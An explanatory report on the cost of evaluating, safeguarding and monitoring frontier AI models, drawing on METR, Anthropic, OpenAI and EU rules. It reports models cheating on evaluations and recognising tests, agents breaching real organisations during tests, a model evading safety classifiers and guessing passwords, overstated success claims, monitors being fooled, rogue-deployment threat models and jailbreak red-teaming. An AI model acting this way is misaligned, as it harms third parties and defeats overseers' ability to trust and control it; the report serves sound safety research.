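Even with a good test and a large enough budget, an evaluator may be unable to tell what the result means, as happened when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, to get a better score. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness, and the estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

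| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. There are few long tasks, and discarding the cheating attempts for the middle row left METR with no data for several of the most informative ones. That row's interval extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work. METR still concluded that the model wasn't significantly more capable than others, but despite paying for a full set of runs, it had to rely on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

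A larger computation budget would hardly have helped, because someone has to judge which attempts involved cheating. METR's suite has 228 tasks. If a model attempts each task six times and a researcher paid $150 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each record, the checking would cost about $51,000, almost ten times the cost of AISI's 535 cyber runs. Longer tasks produce longer records, so checking takes more labour as the time horizon grows, unless AI models do most of the reading. If they do, evaluators have to check that those models can detect new kinds of cheating.

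Models that recognise tests cause a related problem. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment. If a model behaves better because it suspects a test, the evaluator can't correct for this by running the same test more often. Someone has to make the test more realistic, as Anthropic did for Petri 2.0.

METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had caught and reported several incidents, which suggests that OpenAI might also catch something worse. If a future model showed far fewer problems, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators could not rule this out with an ordinary pre-release test and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. As models get better at hiding what they do, a clean result therefore becomes weaker evidence, and evaluators need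 more expensive evidence to support the same conclusion.

This may not continue indefinitely. Cheating depends partly on the instructions and the harness, as METR points out, so better-written tasks could reduce it. Developers could also train models to cheat less, but it would be hard to show that such a model had become more honest and not just better at hiding its cheating.

### Keeping a model under test away from real systems

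A test of hacking ability has to give the model realistic tools and targets without letting it access anyone else's computers. Several tests in 2026 failed to prevent such access. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April.

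The response to the 2026 incidents included reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, halting some evaluations, pausing training at times and transferring about 150 engineers. At $150 an hour and 40 hours a week, 150 engineers cost $900,000 a week, more than the $800,000 cost of running ten large benchmarks eight times each. Three months of their work would cost about $11.7 million.

The review itself might be cheaper. If each run is about as long as those on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an AI judge could read all 141,000 runs for around $260,000 at Claude Opus 4.1 prices. At ten minutes per run, human review would take 23,500 hours and cost $3.5 million. There is no public figure for the cost of the halt, but it delays evidence about every model waiting to be tested.

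These costs come partly from ordinary mistakes, which developers can correct once for all their later models. Developers can also share a well-designed sandbox, as evaluators already share Inspect. But the same mistake matters more with a stronger model, because a weak model may never find the gap in a badly sealed environment, or may be unable to use it. Developers therefore have to check the containment again for each more capable model, since an environment that held the previous model may not hold the new one.

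Multiplying the 2026 cost by the number of future models would be a mistake, because the incidents may have prompted repairs that last for years. The incidents are evidence that the consequences of a faulty test get worse as models become more capable, but they are weaker evidence that every test will need 150 engineers.

### What data would settle the question

The uncertainty about the exponent k is the easiest to remove. If AISI publishes the human time, token count and model for each of its 289 tasks, other researchers can fit the line in both directions and separate the effect of longer tasks from that of more efficient models. They would also need separate counts of total and newly generated tokens, because an agent reads the same text many times and providers often charge less for text a model has already processed.

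What AISI calls the minimum informative budget would be a useful measure of the cost of whole evaluations. It is the budget above which a further increase no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. An evaluator could report it in dollars for five or six successive frontier models, once on a fixed set of tasks and once on tasks near each model's limit. If the budget fell for the fixed tasks but rose for those near the limit, Cottier would be right about both trends. If it fell for both, the case for growing computation costs would be much weaker.

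Evaluators also need to track staff time. They could record the hours they spend writing new tasks, looking for cheating and checking containment, and the number of runs they discard. These records would be especially useful for models that a developer tests with the same harness and standard of proof. Without them, if an evaluator spent twice as much on a new model, it would be hard to tell whether the testing was more difficult or just more thorough.

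Forecasting methods could also be tested directly. Before starting the long runs on a new model, a team could publish its predictions from runs of 1 million tokens. These would include which previously unsolved tasks the model will complete, because those tasks would be the most informative test. If the predictions held for several releases in a row, evaluators could keep the most expensive runs for the few models near a threshold.

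## How far can evidence on one model serve for the next?

Developers can avoid some repeat testing by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. If the new model is no more capable, behaves no worse and has equally strong safeguards, the earlier conclusion about risk should hold for it too. The developer still needs evidence about the new model, but only enough to show that these conditions hold, which can take much less work than assessing its risk from scratch.

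### Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5

Anthropic used this reasoning in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 was an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic mainly compared it with two other models. Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use, was the reference for alignment. Claude Mythos 5 was the main reference for biology, AI research and cybersecurity.

| Area | New evidence about Opus 5 | Conclusion that relies on comparison |
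|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Five automated evaluations and a small protein-design experiment | Opus 5 can't replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons |
| AI research | Benchmarks, staff experience and internal measures of research speed | Opus 5 is below the threshold for automating AI research |
| Cybersecurity | Five capability evaluations, tests by AISI and attacks on the safeguards | Safeguards like those of Fable 5 are suitable, with one change |
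| Alignment | An automated audit, monitoring of internal use, a review of training data and tests by AISI | The overall risk is still very low |

Anthropic left out the most laborious tests: red-teaming sessions with biology experts, dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons, and uplift trials. The company says it may omit such work for a model that doesn't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

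Anthropic still did a lot of new work on alignment. While monitoring internal use, it found that Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. An intermediate version, accidentally logged out of a service, tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic could judge that this behaviour was no worse than that of Mythos 5 only because it had looked for the same behaviour in both models.

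Evidence of danger carries over from a weaker model to a stronger one. Anthropic already treated Claude Sonnet 4.6 as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. Opus 5 is broadly more capable, so Anthropic treated it the same way and applied the corresponding safeguards, although it is hard to be sure that a model has this ability. Anthropic points out that this uncertainty matters less when the safeguards are already in place. A developer can therefore save on testing by assuming that a model has a dangerous ability, but it then has to pay to run the safeguards.

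### When the scores don't separate two models

A new model is easy to assess by comparison when the reference model is clearly more capable. ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, tests whether a model can exploit 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model had ten attempts per flaw, five of them with a prompt to keep trying if it stopped early. Mythos 5 produced 132 complete exploits, Opus 5 produced 99 and Opus 4.8 produced two. Opus 5 was therefore weaker than Mythos 5, but comparing it with its direct predecessor, Opus 4.8, would have shown a large increase in risk, so an assessment of Opus 4.8 could not have carried over.

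The results in biology were much closer. On virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and human experts averaged 0.22. In another test, models predicted which of 1,000 modified virus shells would assemble correctly. The viruses were harmless ones used in gene therapy, and the sequences were unpublished, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 in every version of this test.

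Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 5 less capable than Mythos 5 of helping with novel weapons, partly because of a protein design experiment. In each run, the model had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan a campaign and design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its only run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one of its two runs, after it gave up on avoiding the related protein, and nothing in the other.

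Three runs are very weak evidence on their own. If the two models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that the success was Mythos 5's. Anthropic had other reasons for its judgement. Opus 5 repeatedly spent hours checking its own work instead of finishing the task. When both models received eight graded reports from earlier attempts at designing RNA sequences, Opus 5 made slightly worse use of them on all but one measure.

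The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on Opus 5's tendency to check its work excessively, which a better prompt or harness might correct. If users found a way to stop this, Anthropic would lose one of its main reasons for considering Mythos 5 the stronger model. An uplift trial with experts might have revealed this, but it is one of the tests that the comparison allowed Anthropic to skip.

### Conditions for a valid comparison

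An earlier conclusion carries over only under several conditions:

- The assessment of the reference model was sound and still holds.
- Evaluators give both models the same tools, computation and effort, on tests that can still tell them apart.
- The new model is not more capable in the relevant area by more than a margin chosen in advance.
- It behaves no worse, and its safeguards work at least as well.
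- People will not use it with more powerful tools or in more dangerous settings.

Old tests often fail the second condition. Anthropic dropped one cybersecurity benchmark because the best models were scoring at or near the maximum. On Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, Opus 5 beat the highest human thresholds on all but two tasks. Anthropic used to rule out dangerous ability when a model failed these tasks, but no longer relies on them. If two models both score 100%, one may still be much more capable than the other.

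The third condition needs a margin because a test that finds no difference may be too imprecise to detect one. Anthropic combines its benchmark results into a single index, adapted from Epoch AI's. Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% confidence interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Anthropic calls the two statistically indistinguishable.

An interval for the difference is more useful. Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of about 2.4 and 2.1. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.4² + 2.1²), or about 3.2. The 95% interval for the lead of Opus 5 is then

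**0.8 ± 1.96 × 3.2, or roughly −5 to +7 points**

Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 130 on this scale in June 2024, so Anthropic's models have gained about 1.3 points a month since then. At that rate, a lead of seven points would be equal to more than five months of progress. The true uncertainty may be smaller, because the two models were tested on many of the same benchmarks and their errors are probably correlated. But models with indistinguishable scores can still differ in capability, so a developer that wants to apply a conclusion about one model to the next has to show that any lead is too small to matter.

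Small differences can also add up. Suppose a developer compares each model only with the one before it, and each is two points more capable than the last. No single difference would be large enough to detect on this index, but the fifth successor would be ten points, or almost eight months of progress, ahead of the only model that had a full assessment. Anthropic's conclusion on alignment relies on a short chain of such comparisons, because the assessment of Fable 5 was an update of the one for Claude Mythos Preview. A developer can limit the drift by comparing every new model with the last one it assessed in full.

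### What the European rules allow

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with part of the AI Act, has rules for reusing evidence from one model for another (text available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). For any given risk, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three conditions are met. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, both general and specific to the risk, apart from a negligible margin or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Third, the developer must not know of any other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

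*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the clause with a company that trains three sizes of model at once, such as Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it can use the clause for Sonnet.

The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report on it. A model that skipped part of the assessment therefore doesn't seem to qualify as a reference for the next one, which should prevent long chains of models that each rely on the one before. An exception covers models that were on the market before the Code was published in 2025, but it is unlikely to help frontier developers, whose new models are far more capable than those were.

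A similarly safe model still needs a check for new risks, the lightweight benchmarks and a written justification. But the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards, or update its report on the model every six months. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of that report.

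The time saved may be worth more than the money. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for evaluating most risks. That is four weeks, and a leading model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for seven. A developer that can show its model is similarly safe does not have to give outside evaluators this time before release.

However, the saving depends on the reference model keeping its status. If it loses that status, for example because someone discovers a danger that the original assessment missed, the developer has six months to find another reference or run the tests it skipped. If three models relied on the same reference, all three would need a new reference or the skipped tests within the same six months.

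### What makes an assessment expire

Even a full assessment doesn't last indefinitely. Under the Code, a developer must update its report when it has reason to think the case for the model's safety no longer holds. The reason can be a change to the model or its use, such as more training, new tools or more test-time compute. It can also be a serious incident involving a similar model or a better method of evaluation, so evidence can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. When a developer changes a model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change.

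A developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's abilities, behaviour and tools have stayed the same, it qualifies as similarly safe, or a more capable model will replace it within a month.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns these rules into a policy for an imaginary developer. The developer runs lighter, possibly automated tests each time the effective compute used in training doubles and after each stage of post-training. It also runs them before it gives the model new tools, gives more of its teams access or relies on the model for important internal work. Growth in compute triggers few tests, because even a thousandfold increase is only about ten doublings. The tests triggered by new tools and wider access could become much more frequent, depending on how often the developer finds new uses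 for the model.

The framework also quotes EU guidelines under which everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run counts as the same model. A new post-trained version can therefore legally count as the same model but still need new evidence, as the setback from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 illustrated.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies and finds that all but Cohere's, xAI's and NVIDIA's specify when or how often to evaluate models. These nine policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards.

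### A full assessment for each advance

A model that goes beyond the frontier has no reference. Anthropic could use Mythos 5 to assess Opus 5, but only because it had already assessed Mythos 5. Comparison therefore changes how often a developer has to pay. It pays for a full assessment with each advance and for a much cheaper comparison with each other release. If A of a developer's N models are advances, the yearly cost is

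**A × F + (N − A) × L**

where F is the cost of a full assessment and L the cost of a comparison. Suppose F is $5 million and L is $1 million (both invented). A developer that releases four models pays $8 million if one of them is an advance, but $20 million if all four are. If only one is an advance and it later loses its status as a reference, completing the tests on the other three brings the total back to $20 million.

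The Code applies the comparison separately to each risk, so an advance in one area may leave the others unaffected. A model with better hacking skills but no more knowledge of biology might need a full assessment only for cybersecurity. But general improvements often raise several abilities at once. Opus 5 went from two complete exploits to 99, though Anthropic didn't deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks.

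The relevant frontier is also each developer's own most capable model. To use another company's model as a reference, a developer needs enough information to assess that model itself, including its parameters, which rivals don't share for their closed models. If ten companies reach the same level of capability one after another, each may have to pay for a full assessment, even though the last nine are matching a model that has already been tested. A fully documented open model could serve as a shared reference, but only for models no more capable than it is.

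Comparison is therefore a good answer to the first view for followers and minor versions. It is a much weaker answer for the models that cause the most concern, because nobody has assessed an equally capable model to compare them with.

### Assessing the company instead of the model

Evaluators can assess a whole company periodically instead of tying their work to model releases. METR did this in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. For the report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies' staff used them.

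METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. Its answer depended on three kinds of evidence, which it describes in its METR progress report:

- To find out what the agents could do, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.
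- To judge what they might try to do, it examined real incidents and the incentives that training creates. It gave little weight to benchmarks of behaviour or to artificial demonstrations of misalignment.
- To assess whether they would get away with it, it studied the companies' monitoring. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and, playing the part of an AI model, disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning.

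METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR considers periodic assessment much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model when it goes on sale. It says its broad analysis and deep access let it reach a conclusion without the caveats its earlier projects needed. Another good reason to look at the whole company is that whether a misaligned model can do harm before its release depends on monitoring and access controls that protect against many models at once.

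Some of this evidence could apply even to a model beyond the frontier. METR learned from the companies that their best models could not reason at length without writing the reasoning down. If the next model has the same architecture, this limitation should still apply, however capable the model is. METR would still need to measure how much the new model can do without written reasoning, but it wouldn't have to repeat all of its earlier work.

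Anthropic now combines the two approaches. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, it publishes Risk Reports that cover its models together, every three to six months according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy also covers external review of these reports, including the choice of reviewers and their access. Anthropic still publishes a system card for each new model, explaining whether the model changes the overall assessment.

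Regular reports make the largest part of the cost more predictable. A company that publishes two a year pays for two comprehensive assessments, whether it releases three models or ten. But models can improve considerably between reports. If time horizons double every four months, they become about 1.7 times longer in three months and 2.8 times longer in six. METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. A company could therefore release a much more capable model just after a report, with only a short comparison to support it.

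METR has continued both its company-level exercises and its reports on particular models. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second company-level exercise from August to October 2026, about six months after the first. It also lists nine reports on particular models in 2025 but only two in 2026, the later one in September. The drop suggests a change of emphasis, although companies' willingness to give access may also have affected the number of reports.

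### One model with two scores

Evidence from one test setup can fail to carry over to another even when the model stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

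This matters for comparison because evaluators might test a model with one harness while customers use another. Suppose a reference model had scored 70% with the standard harness, and its developer had judged that level of ability acceptable. GPT-6 Astra would appear slightly weaker, so it would be judged acceptable too. But customers who used OpenAI's features would have a far more capable system than the one evaluators had tested.

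ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test anything dangerous, and not every change of harness has such a large effect. On ExploitBench, prompting Opus 5 to keep trying raised its average only from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 steps the benchmark counts. But a developer can't know how large a change's effect is until it runs a test. The cost of that test is the per-deployment cost S in the first section's sum, and it can recur many times for one model. Evaluators can reduce it by testing the most powerful harness they expect anyone to use, since a conclusion that holds for that harness should also hold for weaker ones, though somebody may eventually build a better one.

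### A trial that was old when it appeared

Studies with human participants have a different problem, because more capable models can be released before the study ends. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet.

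The models made no significant difference to the main result, which was whether participants completed the core workflow. About 5.2% of the group with AI did so, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a pooled analysis, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit.

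The participants did their laboratory work between June and August 2025, about six months before publication. If the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months, it would have almost tripled by publication. Time horizons don't measure how well a model helps a novice in a laboratory, but the gap is too large to assume that the result still held for the newest models.

This problem is worse because the trial did not find a large benefit. If it had, the finding would have stayed useful, since developers could reasonably have assumed that stronger models would help at least as much. A reassuring result applies only to models no more capable than those in the trial, and by February 2026 those were no longer the models of greatest concern. The trial is still valuable as evidence that a model can score highly on biology benchmarks without making novices competent in the laboratory.

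Researchers who repeat the trial with newer models can reuse the tasks, the training for staff and the scoring rules, which makes the second trial cheaper to design. They would still need new participants and several more weeks in a laboratory. A fair comparison would also need a new control group without AI, rather than the first trial's results, because later novices could differ in skill and ordinary internet searches now give people more help from AI than they did in 2025.

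## Does the cost of running safeguards and monitoring fall?

For one well-documented safeguard, the per-use cost (u in the first section's sum) fell more than twentyfold in less than a year. The developer also has to fit the safeguard to each new model and test it there, and the cost of that work has not fallen in the same way.

### Two generations of classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block answers that would help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language, which allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to write many example requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. In the first generation, one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer.

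Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of harmless requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points. The estimated increase in refusals is imprecise because it amounts to about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was not statistically significant.

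Before that, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computation, so Anthropic changed it. The results in the previous paragraph are for the changed version. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration system. The 339 participants who got past at least one of its eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

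The second generation appeared in January 2026, when Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a system with two stages. The first is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its text. As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

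**p = σ(w · x + b)**

Here x is the list of activations, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed x. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

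If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a classifier that Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the answer together with the request, and the system combines its score with the probe's. The probe can afford many false alarms because it only sends an exchange on for a closer look. During a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it sent on about 5.5% of exchanges. The cost per exchange is roughly

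**u = cost of probe + share sent on × cost of second classifier**

The first term is almost zero, so the cost depends mainly on the share sent on. If that share doubled, for example because many more customers asked legitimate questions about dangerous chemicals, the cost would nearly double.

### What "1%" and "40 times cheaper" refer to

Anthropic says the new system adds about 1% to computation, while Cunningham and colleagues say it cuts computation by a factor of 40, but the two figures have different baselines. Their paper compares four systems, with the first generation's computation set to 100.

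| System | Relative cost | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe first, classifier second | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

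The "40 times" figure compares the final system with the second, which was the most expensive of the four (150 / 3.5 ≈ 43). The final system is about 29 times cheaper than the first. The "1%" figure is a share of the cost of running the guarded model. If the first system added 23.7% to that cost, the final system, at 3.5% of the first system's cost, would add about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's figure.

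The match is partly luck, because the two percentages are for different models. Anthropic measured the 23.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a larger model. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of running a more expensive model, so one that adds 1% on Opus 4.0 would add about 5% on a model that cost a fifth as much to run.

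How much refusals fell also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the paper's comparison, the first generation refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems in that comparison refused less than the final one.

Some of the saving came from ordinary engineering. Replacing the expensive classifier with one based on a newer model, and running it more efficiently, cut its cost to a third even without the two-stage design. Developers can expect similar savings as small models improve.

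### Expert testing, bought again

The final system needed its own red-teaming campaign. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts, for prizes of up to $35,000. They found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. The other three systems in the table had separate campaigns, which brought the total to almost 1.7 million attempts.

The 1,736-hour campaign provides weaker evidence than the 3,000-hour one, so the drop in hours doesn't show that the same testing now takes less work. If the final system were no better than the first generation, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. These figures treat the attempts as independent, which they aren't. Bounty hunters can also miss weaknesses that other testers find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table,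 but experts outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

At $150 an hour, 1,736 hours of work is worth about $260,000. Anthropic probably paid much less, since a bounty programme pays only for success. The public demonstration paid $55,000 in prizes for about 3,700 hours of work, or about $15 an hour. The $260,000 figure is still useful for comparing the cost of testing with the cost of running the classifiers.

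| Yearly cost of running the model | First generation, at 23.7% | Second generation, at 1% | Red-teaming, 1,736 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1.2 million | $50,000 | $260,000 |
| $26 million | $6.2 million | $260,000 | $260,000 |
| $1 billion | $237 million | $10 million | $260,000 |

A large developer saves a great deal, and the cost of testing is small by comparison. For a developer that spends less than $26 million a year on running the model, one round of expert testing now costs more than a year of running the safeguard. With the first generation's overhead, that threshold would have been $1.1 million. The total cost is lower for every developer, but testing makes up a larger share of it.

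### Whether a probe works on the next model

A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations. The next model's activations may have a different length, and then the old weights can't be applied. Even if the length is the same, separate training can give the same position in the activations a different meaning. Cunningham and colleagues trained one probe on Claude Sonnet 4 for their experiments, while the final system uses the activations of Sonnet 4.5, the model it guards. They didn't test whether a probe made for one would work on the other. A model that differs from its predecessor only by a little extra training might keep enough of the old structure for the old probe to work, but a developer would have to check.

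Training a new probe is cheap because the labelled examples can be reused. The developer runs them through the new model once and fits the probe's weights to the resulting activations. Running a hypothetical set of 100,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each would cost $3,000 at $15 per million tokens, the price of reading text with Claude Opus 4.1. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their examples, since more didn't improve the probe.

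Google DeepMind's experience suggests that the main difficulty is making the probe reliable. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well as a language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a probe and passing only the uncertain cases to a language model gave better results than using the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. Training on long texts fixed this but cost more than ten times as much, so the team designed new kinds of probe to handle long texts after training on short ones. Even these didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their methods.

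The comparisons also leave out some small costs. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) notes that the near-zero cost of a probe covers only the final calculation. Extracting, storing and moving the activations adds to the cost, and text from elsewhere must first be run through the model. The paper didn't measure these costs.

A classifier that reads only text can guard a new model without retraining, and evidence about it may also carry over better. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers guarding two different Claude models and argued that the difference between the models hardly affected the result, because the strength of the classifier matters most. A probe lowers the cost per use by tying the safeguard more closely to one model, so every new model needs a new probe, a new threshold and new tests of the combination. Cunningham and colleagues advise that regular human red-teaming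 remains essential, and they found that even a bug in the surrounding software can undo a good classifier.

### Monitoring agents costs far more than 1%

The classifiers look for one kind of content, but a developer monitoring an agent has to check a long series of actions for many kinds of misbehaviour, including data theft, destructive commands and unauthorised access.

OpenAI used to concentrate this monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its largest reinforcement-learning runs. It extended the monitoring in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, it requires monitoring of every use with tools. In September, OpenAI's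 *Safety overview* (2026) announced that similar monitoring would cover customers' use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost".

OpenAI's design resembles Anthropic's. Classifiers read the model's activations to check every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. Yet OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored, with large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI doesn't break this figure down, but a thorough investigation can easily use more computation than the activity it examines. If the classifiers passed on 5% of the work and each investigation used four times as much computation as the work it examined, the overhead would be 20%.

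Monitoring would add $200 million to every $1 billion of computation it covers, almost 60 times the $3.4 million estimate for testing a model before release. The third view's claim that the safety bill is small is therefore much more accurate for tests than for monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its computation it monitors, so the total is unknown. A spokesperson said the cost came from internal research and that customers wouldn't pay for it.

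There is no earlier figure to compare with the 20%, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the per-use overhead of monitoring is falling. Experience with classifiers suggests it could fall a lot, but monitoring a larger share of computation can cancel the reduction. If the overhead dropped from 20% to 10% while the monitored share of all computation rose from a fifth to three-fifths, monitoring would rise from 4% to 6% of the total.

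### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

The value of this spending depends on what information the monitor gets. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. To measure this, OpenAI gives one monitor the reasoning, another the actions, and a third both, as in real use. It then counts how much of the same misbehaviour each one catches.

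In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was substantially less monitorable than earlier models. Astra's reasoning contained less information about its misbehaviour, and the model could complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning at all. OpenAI has not established the cause. It warns that if the decline continued, it would soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

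A decline like this makes monitoring less useful even if its price doesn't change. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of serious cases with one model and 70% with the next (invented figures). The developer pays the same overhead, but the share of serious cases the monitor misses has tripled, from 10% to 30%. Even if the new model produces half as many serious cases, the number missed rises by half. To get back to 90%, the developer might have to pay for more investigation or develop another method.

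OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions would be obvious from the actions alone, and that the loss matters most for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately poor work on safety research. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions. OpenAI is studying activation monitoring as an alternative because probes don't depend on written reasoning.

Developers can share some of the work of measurement, but some of it is repeated. OpenAI has published much of its test suite for other developers to use, though some of the tests rely on private data. It has also retroactively added results for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to their system cards. Building the tests is a one-off cost, but the decline in Astra became visible only because OpenAI ran them again.

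### The cost of human review

Automated monitors leave some decisions to people. The labour required is easy to calculate:

**hours per day = flags per day × minutes per flag / 60**

OpenAI's simulation of Astra at work gives realistic flag rates. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last step, and used a monitor to grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at grade 3 and Sol 73 times, and it gave neither a 4. Grades 1 and 2, which include overstated claims of success, were far more common.

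The table applies these rates to a company with a million tasks a day and assumes that each flag takes a reviewer 15 minutes, at $150 an hour.

| Flags that people review | Share of tasks | Flags per day | Hours per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3, GPT-6 Astra | 0.063% | 627 | 157 | $8.6 million |
| Grade 3, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.135% | 1,346 | 337 | $18.4 million |
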